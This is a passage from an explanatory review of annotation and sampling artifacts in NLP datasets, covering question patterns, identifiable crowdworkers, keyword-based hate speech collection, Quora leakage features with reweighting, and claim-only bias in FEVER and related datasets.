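When many questions follow a pattern like "What is the name", the dataset covers less of the task than its creators intended, so a model trained on it may do badly on other kinds of questions. This can happen even when the pattern doesn't give away the answer, which could be any name in the passage.

Parmar and colleagues tested this on seven of the datasets. They trained models only on items with the dominant pattern, then tested them separately on items with and without it. They scored the answers with F1, which combines how much of the correct answer a model gives with how much of its answer is correct, and has a maximum of 100. The smaller models averaged 55.9 on items with the pattern and 42.2 on the rest. DROP had by far the largest gap, with scores of 75.7 and 31.8. A model trained only on "How many" questions, which need a number for an answer, may not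 have learned to answer with a name or a date.

The results of training on the full datasets suggest that most of the original gap came from a lack of suitable training examples, and little of it from the items without the pattern being harder. The DROP model's score on questions without the pattern rose from 31.8 to 78.9, slightly higher than its score on questions with the pattern (76.0). Across all seven datasets, the averages were 56.4 with the pattern and 52.4 without it. The remaining four points could reflect either a reliance on the patterns or a difference in difficulty.

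The narrow training data affected larger models less. They averaged 54.5 on items with the pattern and 50 on the rest. This comparison somewhat favors the larger models, because Parmar and colleagues did not test one on DROP. Leaving DROP out for the smaller models too reduces their gap from 13.7 points to about 8.6, still nearly twice that of the larger models. Size helped less with BART, another family of language models, with a gap of 13 points for the smaller version and 10.9 for the larger. All of these models date from 2020 or earlier and are tiny by current standards.

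Narrow wording may also explain less of a model's failure on new data than it first appears to. Hansen and Søgaard trained a BERT classifier on CCPE-M to identify statements about taste in films. Its F1 was 79.1 on the original test set and 65.9 on Reddit comments, where "like" is much rarer. Replacing "like" with "love" in the test set hardly changed the score, but "am out of this world passionate about" lowered it to 73.8. The researchers then replaced about a fifth of the uses of "like" in the training data with other expressions. The score with the unusual phrase rose to 78.2, nearly closing the gap, but the score on Reddit rose only to 67.5. Most of the drop on Reddit probably had other causes, such as the difference between spoken conversation and written comments.

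### Writers whom a model can recognise

Workers also have their own habits, which matter most when a few people write much of the dataset. Researchers often look for a small group of reliable workers and let each of them write many examples. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* examines the consequences for MultiNLI and two datasets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Workers based the OpenBookQA questions on scientific facts and the CommonsenseQA questions on pairs of everyday concepts.

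| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Share written by the top five | Accuracy without writer's identity | Accuracy with writer's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 53.6% | 55.3% |

The last two columns show the effect of adding a code for the writer to each example and training BERT on the result. Accuracy rose in all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). In MultiNLI, the code alone can't predict the label, because every worker wrote a sentence for each label. It can help only in combination with the text, for example if one worker uses a certain word only for contradictions and another uses it for every label.

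A model does not normally receive the writer's identity, but it may be able to infer it from the text. To test this, the researchers trained BERT to identify which of the five most prolific workers had written an example, or whether someone else had. Its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five CommonsenseQA workers, 0.8 for the worker who had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and below 0.5 for the MultiNLI workers. In general, BERT was better at identifying workers who had written more.

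The remaining experiment tested models on writers they had not seen in training. The researchers removed all the examples by five minor contributors from the training data, tested the model on those examples, and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. They repeated this with five different groups of contributors for each dataset. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for every group, by between 12 and 23 points. Results were mixed on the other datasets, ranging from 9.5 points lower to 6.5 points higher on CommonsenseQA and from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher on MultiNLI. The 23-point drop is imprecise because it comes from a test on fewer than 50 questions, but accuracy fell for all five OpenBookQA groups, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result.

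A drop of this kind can also occur because some people write harder questions, whatever their style. The researchers therefore ran a further test on the top five writers in each dataset. They started with a model trained on none of a given writer's examples, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of those examples from the test set to the training set, removing other training examples at random to keep its size constant. The added examples should raise accuracy quickly if the problem is the writer's unfamiliar habits, but make little difference if the writer's questions are inherently hard.

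Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five writers in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Their questions were therefore not too hard for the model, which only needed some examples of their writing. The test does not separate style from subject matter, so part of the gain could come from writers returning to the same topics. Such repetition would still be a peculiarity of the writer rather than of the task.

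On MultiNLI, the extra examples hardly helped, which suggests that writers there differed mostly in how difficult their examples were. The researchers attribute this to MultiNLI being far larger and less dominated by a few people. A model trained on it has already seen examples from hundreds of writers, so a new writer's examples are less likely to be unfamiliar.

### Workers who take mental shortcuts

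Some habits may come from a general tendency to save effort. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) tried to measure crowdworkers' heuristics, the mental shortcuts that let people decide quickly. They paid 73 people on Mechanical Turk to write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, asking for hard questions and limiting each worker to about 32.

The researchers recorded how long each worker took and how much the worker typed. They also checked whether the worker put the correct answer first, took it from the first or last sentence of the passage, reused the same phrasing, or copied from the passage. None of these proves that a worker used a heuristic. As a check, 49 of the workers took cognitive reflection tests, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. Workers who showed more signs of heuristics tended to do worse on these tests, though the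 correlations were moderate.

These workers' questions were also easier to answer from incomplete information. Malaviya and colleagues tested this with partial-input classifiers, which were given only part of what a reader would need, such as the question and options without the passage. The more a writer seemed to rely on heuristics, the more often these classifiers answered that writer's questions correctly. Putting the correct answer first and copying from the passage predicted this better than working quickly or typing little, so haste may be only part of the reason workers leave artifacts. The relationship was much weaker for single questions than for a worker's average, so these measures are more useful for identifying such workers than for identifying bad questions.

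Malaviya and colleagues also trained models on questions from the third of workers who relied most on heuristics, then tested them on everyone else's questions. They repeated this for each of seven measures of heuristic use. Accuracy averaged 85.1%, compared with 87.5% after training on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers. It was also 87.5% when they mixed all the workers' questions and split them at random. In this dataset, testing on new workers lowered accuracy only when the training questions came from the workers who relied most on heuristics. The limit on how much each worker could write may explain the difference from OpenBookQA, but they did not run the experiment without the limit.

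The researchers did not find what leads workers to use heuristics. Passage length, the number of names in a passage, and the number of questions a worker had already written had little or no relation to heuristic use. Tiredness could still matter in larger projects, since no worker in this study wrote enough to become very tired.

### Which habits more workers can cancel

Hiring more people and limiting how much each one writes should weaken individual habits, but not habits that all the workers share. Let b_i stand for how much more often worker i uses a certain word under one label than under the others. This can be split into a part s, which is the same for all workers, and a part d_i, which is peculiar to worker i and averages out to zero across all the people who might have taken the job. If worker i writes a share p_i of the dataset, the strength of the association in the whole dataset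 is:

Σ p_i b_i = s + Σ p_i d_i

If the d_i are independent and have standard deviation σ, the last term has standard deviation σ√(Σ p_i²). When n workers write equal amounts, this is σ/√n. Suppose s is 2 percentage points and σ is 5. Individual habits then typically shift the result by 1 point with 25 workers and by 0.1 points with 2,500, while the shared part remains 2 points.

When some workers write far more examples than others, the number of workers overstates how well their individual habits average out. If p_i is the share of examples written by worker i, then 1/Σ p_i² is the number of equally productive workers whose habits would average out just as well. Based on the shares of the top five writers, this number is at most about 12 for OpenBookQA's 84 workers, 10 for CommonsenseQA's 132 and 67 for MultiNLI's 380.

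MultiNLI shows that the artifacts writers have in common can be large. Models trained on it did about as well on examples from new writers as on examples from writers in the training data, yet classifiers that saw only the hypothesis did far better than the majority baseline. They could hardly have done this across hundreds of writers unless many of them had the same habits.

*Reducing Annotation Artifacts in Crowdsourcing Datasets for Natural Language Processing* (Han, Kim and Oh, 2020) also provides some direct evidence. Three separate groups of 15 workers each wrote hypotheses for the same 15 SNLI captions. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on one group's sentences beat chance by 18.9 points on other sentences from that group, and by 7.6 and 7.1 points on sentences from the other two. People who had never worked together therefore shared some habits. The true overlap may be larger,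 because the other two groups had to include prescribed words, which disrupted their usual choices. But the study is small, and its scores varied a lot between runs.

A test set written by new workers can expose the habits of individual writers, but it will miss habits that come from the instructions, because the new workers have read them too. To reduce those habits, researchers have to change what workers read, for instance by showing each worker different examples, as Parmar and colleagues recommend.

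If a language model replaces the crowd, all the text comes from a single source. Using several models would help only partly, because they share habits too. In Proebsting and Poliak's experiment, a hypothesis-only classifier trained on Llama's sentences was right 91% of the time on Llama's own, 81% on GPT-4's and 70% on Mistral's, compared with about 33% for guessing. Even a large human crowd may now include fewer independent writers than it seems to. Proebsting and Poliak cite a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33% to 46% of the crowdworkers on a summarisation task had probably used a language model. If many workers use the same model, their writing will share its habits, and hiring more of them will not remove the problem.

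## How choosing which examples to include ties features to labels

Collection artifacts often arise because the examples of interest are rare. Dataset builders therefore search for them, and the examples they find also tend to share some irrelevant feature.

### Why builders go looking

Hate speech is rare on social media. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 random tweets from a single day in 2022, and on average only 0.7% were hateful. Silcock and Löwe (2026) point out in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* that when 1% of documents belong to a class, labelling 1,000 random documents yields about ten examples of it. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), a study of posts on Japanese X that aim to provoke anger, reports the same difficulty.

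Builders of hate speech datasets usually find posts by searching for certain words. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 73 had used keywords or hashtags. Builders also collected posts from particular pages (26 datasets) or users (25), and many combined several methods.

A small invented example shows what a search can do. Suppose that 10,000 tweets mention football and 100 of them are abusive. A builder searches for phrases that often occur in sexist remarks about female commentators. The search returns 80 of the abusive football tweets and 20 of the 9,900 harmless ones. On the site, 1% of tweets about football are abusive, but in the dataset 80% are. In general, for examples with a given feature:

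odds of the label in the dataset = odds of the label on the site × (selection rate with the label / selection rate without it)

On the site, the odds that a tweet is abusive are 1 to 99. The search selected 80% of the abusive tweets and about 0.2% of the harmless ones, which multiplied the odds by almost 400, to 4 to 1. As with SNLI, checking the labels would not reveal the problem.

Builders may also find it hard to predict which features a search will favour. In an example from Silcock and Löwe, news articles about contraception that use the phrase "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic views of the subject, even though the phrase seems a precise search term.

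### Question pairs from Quora

Quora Question Pairs is a dataset of about 400,000 pairs of questions from the question-and-answer site Quora. The task is to decide whether the two questions are duplicates, meaning that they ask the same thing. Two random questions are almost never duplicates, so Quora needed a way of choosing pairs that favoured likely duplicates. Its original method returned too many duplicates, so the company added non-duplicates, some of which came from lists of "related questions" that shared a topic but not a meaning.

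Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, showed that a classifier can predict most of the labels without reading the questions. It needs only three numbers for each pair, which they call leakage features:

- how many times the first question occurs in the dataset
- how many times the second question occurs
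- how many other questions form a pair with both of them

Suppose the dataset contains the pairs A–B, A–C, A–E, B–C, B–D and B–F. For the pair A–B, the three features are 3, 4 and 1, because A occurs three times, B occurs four times, and only C forms a pair with both. A program can compute these features from the questions' ID numbers.

| What the classifier uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always gives the same answer) | 50.0% |
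| Occurrences of the first question | 65.9% |
| Occurrences of the second question | 69.8% |
| Number of shared partners | 79.7% |
| All three leakage features | 79.6% |
| 15 simple comparisons of the texts, such as word overlap | 68.2% |
| The full text, read by an LSTM (an older type of neural network) | 82.6% |

Predictions based only on the number of shared partners come within three points of the text-based network. Pairs in which both questions occur often are mostly duplicates, while pairs of a frequent and a rare question mostly are not. Zhang and colleagues, who did not have the full details of Quora's procedure, suspect that the added "related questions" cause this, because each might occur only a few times. The definition of a duplicate may partly explain the pattern too. If two questions both duplicate a third, they duplicate each other, so duplicates would tend to share partners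 in any dataset that gathers likely duplicates.

The counts cover the whole dataset, including the test pairs, so a model that receives one pair at a time cannot compute them. It can still memorize questions from training and learn which kinds of question tend to come with which label. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM on the Quora data, then paired each of the 517,970 distinct training questions with itself. The right answer is always "duplicate", and the model only has to detect that the two texts are identical. It was right 89.5% of the time, and it gave lower duplicate scores to questions that occurred only once in the dataset. This matches the pattern in the labels, although the model had also been trained less on those questions.

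The same three features were informative in some other datasets. They raised accuracy from 68.6% to 78.2% on pairs of news headlines from a fake-news competition run by ByteDance, and from 50.3% to 55.5% on a version of SICK with similarity labels. The gain on SNLI was small, from 33.7% to 36.6%, and came from hypotheses that workers had reused for many captions. The more often one of these hypotheses occurred, the more likely it was to be an entailment. The features did not help on MultiNLI.

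### Weighting the pairs

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a correction, which gives some pairs more weight than others in training and testing. It relies on a model of how the bias came about. They imagine a "leakage-neutral" collection of pairs, in which the leakage features reveal nothing about the label. Let X be the text of a pair, Y its label (1 for a duplicate, 0 otherwise) and L its leakage features. For each pair, the builders intend to include either a duplicate (S = 1) or a non-duplicate (S = 0). They keep the pair if its label matches the intention, so that S = Y, and discard it otherwise, which makes this a form of rejection sampling. The model has two main assumptions:

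P(Y | L) = P(Y)

P(S | X, Y, L) = P(S | L)

The first line means the label is independent of the leakage features in the neutral collection. The second means the builders' intention depends only on the leakage features. Every combination of label and leakage value must also have some chance of being selected, because weighting cannot restore missing pairs.

Under these assumptions, a pair with label y and leakage value l enters the dataset with probability P(S = y | l). The dataset's distribution is therefore the neutral one multiplied by this probability and a constant. Giving each pair the weight

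w = 1 / P(S = y | l)

cancels the probability, so the weighted average of any error measure over the dataset equals its average over the neutral collection, up to the same constant.

The builders' intentions are unknown, but Bayes' rule gives their probabilities from the labels. If q is the share of duplicates among the dataset's pairs with leakage value l, then

P(S = 1 | l) = P(Y=0) q / [ P(Y=0) q + P(Y=1) (1 − q) ]

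When duplicates and non-duplicates are equally common in the neutral collection, this equals q. Suppose 90 of the 100 pairs with some leakage value are duplicates. Each duplicate then gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and each non-duplicate gets 1/0.1, or 10. The 90 duplicates have a total weight of 100, and so do the 10 non-duplicates. A classifier that uses only the leakage value can no longer do better than chance on these pairs.

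Zhang and colleagues estimated q with another classifier. After they scaled the weights to average 1, the smallest was 0.51 and the largest 4,953, so a single pair could count as much as thousands of others. When the estimated probability is close to zero, a small error in it changes the weight greatly. This is probably why the weights did not remove all the leakage. On the weighted test set, a classifier given only the leakage features still scored 54.4%, compared with 51.6% for always giving the same answer.

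They then trained the LSTM with and without the weights and averaged ten runs of each:

| Test | Trained without weights | Trained with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Quora test set | 84.0% | 82.9% |
| Quora test set, weighted | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| Quora questions paired with themselves | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| MSRP (another duplicate-sentence dataset) | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| SICK, similarity labels | 65.0% | 66.1% |

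Weighting lowered the score on the ordinary Quora test but raised it on all the others, as expected if the unweighted model had used the leakage. The improvements on other datasets are modest. Always giving the most common answer would score 66.5% on MSRP's test set, so neither model transferred well to it. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell how far their assumptions hold for Quora, or how closely the neutral collection resembles real questions.

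*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) applies the same approach to words. In a dataset of online comments, 57.4% of those containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. Lowering the first figure to the second would mean giving toxic comments with the word a weight of 0.096/0.574, or about 0.17, and harmless ones a weight of 0.904/0.426, or about 2.1. The target here is explicitly an ideal world in which toxicity is unrelated to whether a comment mentions a group. If gay people do receive more abuse on the site, the weights will remove that association too. That may be the right choice for a fair moderation system, but it goes beyond correcting a sampling error.

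### Football as a sign of abuse

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six datasets for training classifiers to recognise abusive posts. The builders of three started with a random sample and then raised the share of abuse, for example by adding comments from users Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. The builders of the other three collected posts using topics or search terms that they expected to yield abuse.

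Their main example is a dataset of 16,165 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy released in 2016. The search terms had brought in many tweets about women in sport, especially about whether women should commentate on football. As a result, "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the four words with the highest PMI for abuse. In a Twitter dataset that was closer to a random sample, the top ten words were all insults, slurs or swear words.

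To measure the effect, Wiegand and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and gave it 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them as abusive, but the researchers judged at most 5% to be abusive.

They also removed words from the dataset and retrained the classifier. Removing 25 topic words that they considered unrelated to abuse lowered its F1 from 80.5 to 74.7, and removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. Among the search terms, "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abuse and "gamergate" with its absence. The 25 topic words came from only the 100 words most strongly associated with abuse, so the classifier could still use topic words further down the list.

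Most of the dataset's abusive tweets also came from a few accounts. One account posted 99% of the racist tweets, and two posted more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising how these people write or what they write about, much as BERT could recognise prolific crowdworkers. Two other research groups had reported good results from giving their classifiers information about each tweet's author, but had tested them only on this dataset. Wiegand and colleagues recommend limiting the number of posts per author. To weaken the link between topic words and abuse, they suggest adding random tweets that contain those words, since few of these would be abusive.

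### Testing on other datasets

A word like "football" should stop helping a classifier when the test data comes from a different dataset. Wiegand and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on the other five. They merged all kinds of abuse into one class and averaged the F1 scores for abusive and harmless posts. The last column shows the average of the five results for each training set.

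| Training data | Source | Sampling | Abusive posts that contain an abusive word | F1 on the same dataset | Average F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | Random, then boosted | 76.9% | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Founta | Twitter | Random, then boosted | 75.9% | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi | Various | Random, then boosted | 64.7% | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Warner | Various | By topic | 51.3% | 71.8 | 54.9 |
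| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter | By topic | 44.4% | 80.5 | 58.4 |
| Kumar | Facebook | By topic | 32.7% | 70.4 | 62.6 |

Abuse without an abusive word, such as sarcasm or a negative stereotype, should be harder to detect. The Waseem and Hovy dataset contains a lot of it, yet the classifier trained on that dataset scored surprisingly high on the dataset's own test. Its score fell by about 22 points on other datasets, the largest drop of the six, which fits the explanation that topic words and familiar authors had raised its original score. But the sampling method does not predict the size of the drop across all six datasets. Classifiers trained on the three datasets built from boosted random samples lost about 18 points each, while the one trained on Kumar, which was built from selected Facebook pages, lost only 8.

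Other differences between the datasets also affect such a test, including what each set of annotators counted as abuse. For *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) trained BERT to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. The model recognised 94% of the tweets labelled "abusive" in the Founta dataset, but only 35% of the racist tweets and 26% of the sexist ones in the Waseem and Hovy dataset. The researchers attribute this partly to the different definitions of abuse and partly to the range of topics in the training data.

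Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to isolate the effect of sampling by applying both sampling methods to the same source. They took samples of 20,000 posts from a large collection of Wikipedia comments, at random or by searching for words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". The collection already had a boosted share of abuse, so the random samples correspond to Wiegand and colleagues' boosted ones. Razo and Kübler did the same with 1.8 million comments from another platform, Civil Comments.

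Topic samples were harder than random samples on both platforms, but the choice of platform made a much larger difference. F1 for abusive posts was 65.6 with random samples and 52.0 with topic samples on Wikipedia, and 33.7 and 28.9 on Civil Comments. When F1 was averaged over abusive and harmless posts, as Wiegand and colleagues had done, the gap between sampling methods was about 7 points on Wikipedia and about 3 on Civil Comments. The six original datasets had differed by up to 18 points.

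This is good evidence that Wiegand and colleagues' comparison of scores partly reflected the sources of the text, but it does not contradict the result for football tweets. Razo and Kübler always trained and tested on the same kind of sample, where a misleading topic word would still help the classifier, and they left tests across sampling methods to future work. They also did not limit themselves to narrow topics. When they searched only for "Trump", F1 on Civil Comments rose to 38.9, possibly because more of the posts were abusive.

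Harmless posts can be unrepresentative too. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko sorted the Wikipedia comments by topic and found that 54% concerned matters such as editing, sources and deleted articles, which are rare on Twitter. A classifier trained only on these comments wrongly flagged many harmless tweets, apparently because the tweets were unlike any harmless text in its training data. Removing these comments from the full training set left F1 on Wikipedia unchanged at 0.89 and raised it only slightly on tweets, from 0.89 to 0.90. This suggests that over half of the labelled comments added nothing useful.

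### Newer datasets

Tonneau and colleagues compared the topics of existing datasets with the hate speech in a random sample of one day's tweets. Political hate was common on Twitter but relatively rare as a subject for datasets. Across eight languages and four countries, models did better where the datasets covered the same targets as the real hate speech (r = 0.76), whereas more labelled data did not clearly help. With only twelve data points, other differences between the languages and countries could explain the correlation.

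The study's main result is harder to interpret. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks hateful posts above all others, was 40% on existing datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. But a random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful posts, so the score tends to be lower when hate is rarer, even if the model separates the two kinds of post equally well.

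For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) collected Nigerian tweets both at random and by searching for 89 words associated with hate and 45 names of groups. Only 7.5% of the hateful tweets in the keyword sample contained none of these words, compared with 93.8% of those in the random sample. The keyword search therefore found a small and unusual subset of hateful tweets, although the 93.8% figure is based on just 49 hateful tweets.

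The same researchers built another training set in 25 rounds. In each round, they labelled 100 new tweets that a model was confident were hateful, then retrained the model. In the final set, 72.5% of hateful tweets contained none of the original search words. Models trained on this set ranked random tweets better than models trained on the keyword sample, even when both sets had the same size and share of hateful tweets. Both groups of models were tested on the same tweets, so the rarity of hate in those tweets cannot explain the difference.

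Letting a model choose what to label can also preserve the original bias. Silcock and Löwe tested this on social media comments with the task of finding hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of the data. The first 100 labelled comments included 50 hateful ones, all about Muslims. A method for choosing examples then selected 1,000 more for labelling, in ten rounds. Finally, the researchers measured how much of the hate against other religions the trained classifier could find:

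| How the 1,000 further comments were chosen | Hate against other religions found | Hate against Muslims found |
|---|---|---|
| Those the classifier was least sure about | 2% | 10% |
| At random | 17% | 49% |
| Those least like the comments already labelled | 55% | 53% |

The classifier had learned from its first examples to recognise hate against Muslims, but it confidently misclassified most hate against other groups as harmless. Selecting only uncertain cases therefore rarely picked those comments for labelling. The last method, discriminative active learning, trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, so its selections do not depend on what the first classifier learned about hate. Detection was still poor with this method, and fewer than one in five comments flagged as hate were hateful. On a news dataset where the missing topic was sport, nearly every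 method found most of the missing articles. These results come from a small model based on RoBERTa, and starting with hate against a single group is an extreme case.

Some datasets now combine several sampling methods. *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets, used an existing hate classifier to choose half of each year's tweets. It took equal numbers from each tenth of the classifier's score range to include harmless and borderline tweets as well as obvious hate. This reduces the dependence on particular words, but kinds of hate that the classifier systematically misses will still be rare among the high-scoring tweets.

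*GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used keywords to collect only part of its dataset for detecting references to gender in YouTube comments. For each of India, Kenya and Nigeria, the dataset contains 1,500 comments chosen by keyword, 1,500 chosen at random and 200 chosen because they had none of the keywords. About 66% of the keyword comments referred to gender, compared with 24% to 35% of the random ones. The best classifiers, which included one trained on the dataset and GPT-5.4 given only instructions, detected these references about as well in the random comments as in the whole dataset. Their F1 scores on the two differed by no more than a point. Keyword sampling evidently does not have to ruin a dataset that also contains random examples. However, this was a relatively easy case, because references to gender are common and words such as "woman" are a legitimate sign of them,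 whereas "football" is not a legitimate sign of abuse.

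## The same patterns in claims, stories, image questions and preference ratings

Researchers have also found artifacts in datasets where workers altered facts, finished stories, wrote questions about photographs, or chose between two chatbot answers.

### Claims altered to order

FEVER is a dataset for fact verification, the task of deciding whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or does neither. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, describe how a team of 50 trained annotators wrote and labelled its 185,445 claims. An annotator received a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote short factual claims based on it. The annotator then altered each claim in up to six ways, which the guidelines illustrate with the claim that Barack Obama toured the UK:

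| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. |

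In a separate step, annotators who did not know the source sentence searched Wikipedia for evidence and labelled each claim. Unlike in SNLI, the writers did not start from a label. But the alteration often determines the label anyway, because rephrasing a true claim keeps it true and negating it makes it false. The words writers use to negate claims therefore become a sign that a claim is false.

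The researchers noticed part of this problem in trials, when most annotators struggled to negate a claim other than by adding "not". To discourage the habit, they provided more examples and made the interface highlight altered claims containing "not".

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, looked for two-word phrases that give away the label. They ranked phrases by local mutual information (LMI), which is PMI multiplied by the probability that the phrase and the label occur together:

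LMI(phrase, label) = p(phrase, label) × log [ p(label | phrase) / p(label) ]

The extra factor keeps rare phrases from topping the list. These are some of the ten highest-ranked phrases for refuted claims:

| Phrase | Refuted, training set | Refuted, development set |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| unable to | 88% | 95% |
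| only ever | 86% | 82% |

For comparison, refuted claims make up about a fifth of the training set and a third of the development set. Only three of the top ten phrases contain "not". Most of the others express a negative in another way, possibly because the interface had steered annotators away from "not". This explanation is a guess, since nobody compared claims written with and without the highlighting, but negation clearly still predicted the label after the change.

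Here, the equivalent of a hypothesis-only classifier sees the claim without the evidence. Schuster and colleagues got 61.7% with BERT on the development set, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, got 61.5% with RoBERTa, compared with 88.9% when the model also received the evidence. With only supported and refuted claims, RoBERTa scored 79.1% without evidence and 92.2% with it.

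Some claims are obviously true or false to anyone with general knowledge, so artifacts may not explain the whole score. To estimate how much knowledge contributed, Schuster and colleagues trained an older network on the claims twice. It scored 57.3% starting with word representations learned from a large body of text, and 54.1% starting with random ones, so most of its success did not depend on prior knowledge of what words mean. BERT had already been trained on Wikipedia and may have used more knowledge, but it scored only about four points above the 57.3%.

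Models can also predict labels from claims alone when the claims were not written for a dataset. Thorne and Vlachos tested RoBERTa on MultiFC, which contains real claims from fact-checking websites. It scored 46.0% from the claim alone and 44.8% when it also received an accompanying text. This comparison is a poor test of how well models use evidence, because the accompanying texts in MultiFC do not reliably support or refute the claim. Thorne and Vlachos attribute the patterns in datasets of real claims to political viewpoints, and consider FEVER's patterns more problematic because they come from annotators' mental shortcuts.

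### A test in which every claim has both labels

Schuster and colleagues also built a test set on which a claim-only classifier cannot beat chance. They began with a claim and its evidence, then wrote a new claim and new evidence that had the same relation to each other but stated the opposite fact. Exchanging the evidence between the two pairs reverses both labels. One of their examples concerns the basketball player Magic Johnson:

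| Claim | Evidence: "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons." | Evidence: "He played for the Giants and no other team." |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | Refuted (the original pair) | Supported |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | Supported | Refuted |

Each claim and each piece of evidence now appears once with each label. Every phrase, including "did not", therefore goes with "refuted" exactly half the time. The researchers did this for 239 original pairs, which gave a "symmetric" test set of 956 pairs. They left out claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. Two people checked 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.

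Three models trained on FEVER did badly on the new pairs, where guessing would score 50%. NSMN, the leading system at the time, fell from 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.7%. BERT fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, and ESIM, an older network, fell from 80.8% to 55.9%.

These drops may overstate the models' reliance on phrases like "did not". Much of the new evidence is false, such as the statement that Aristotle never visited Athens, so a model that had learned the truth elsewhere might give the wrong answer. Thorne and Vlachos also got higher scores on a later release of the symmetric data: 74.8% for BERT and 78.3% for RoBERTa before any attempt to correct the models' bias. The two studies may not have scored the same kinds of pairs, so the figures are not directly comparable, but these models had evidently learned to use the evidence to some extent.

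### Claims taken from real questions

Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, built a dataset now known as AmbiFC without asking anyone to invent a claim. They started from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Crowdworkers turned the questions into statements, keeping as many of the original words as possible. For example, "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild." Two workers rewrote each question, and their versions differed in only 28 cases. Other workers then judged whether sections of a Wikipedia page supported or refuted the claim.

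Unlike the people who wrote FEVER's claims, people who type a question into a search engine usually don't know the answer, so their wording is less likely to reveal it. A BERT classifier given only the claims scored 62.2%, barely above the 60.5% from always predicting the most common label.

This comparison makes AmbiFC look a little better than it should. The dataset pairs each claim with five or six sections of a page, and most of these sections neither support nor refute it. A claim-only classifier must give the same answer for every section, so even if it could predict from the claim alone whether it was true, it could not predict which sections discuss it. In about 15% of cases, some sections support a claim and others refute it, as with a drinking age of 18, which is right for the UK but wrong for the USA.

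Leaving out the undecided sections gives a fairer comparison. BERT then scored 71.7%, compared with 68.6% for always answering "supported". This three-point margin is much smaller than on FEVER, where a claim-only model scored 79.1% on two equally common labels. Rewriting did introduce one frequent phrase, "there is", which occurs in about 10% of the claims. Thorne and colleagues report that the split between supported and refuted among claims with this phrase has an entropy of 0.86 bits, which corresponds to about 72% and 28%, close to the proportions in the whole dataset.

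### Right and wrong story endings

The ROC story cloze task is a test of common sense in which a model reads four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. Its creators had crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk read the four sentences and write both endings, one that fits and one that does not. In one story, John acts silly to get the attention of a girl at work. She tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wanted her to like him. The worker wrote "The girl found this charming, and gave him a second chance" as the right ending and "John was happy about being rejected" as the wrong one.

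The test's creators had the same person write both endings of each story, so differences between writers could not reveal the answer, and they required each ending to be sensible when read alone. Other workers rated the completed stories, and the creators kept only the clear cases. Nine simple methods all scored close to chance on the test.

*The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple classifier that judged single story endings correctly 64.5% of the time without reading the stories, where guessing would score 50%. It used the length of an ending, sequences of four characters, and sequences of up to five words. The researchers replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with their grammatical categories so that the word sequences mostly captured style rather than subject.

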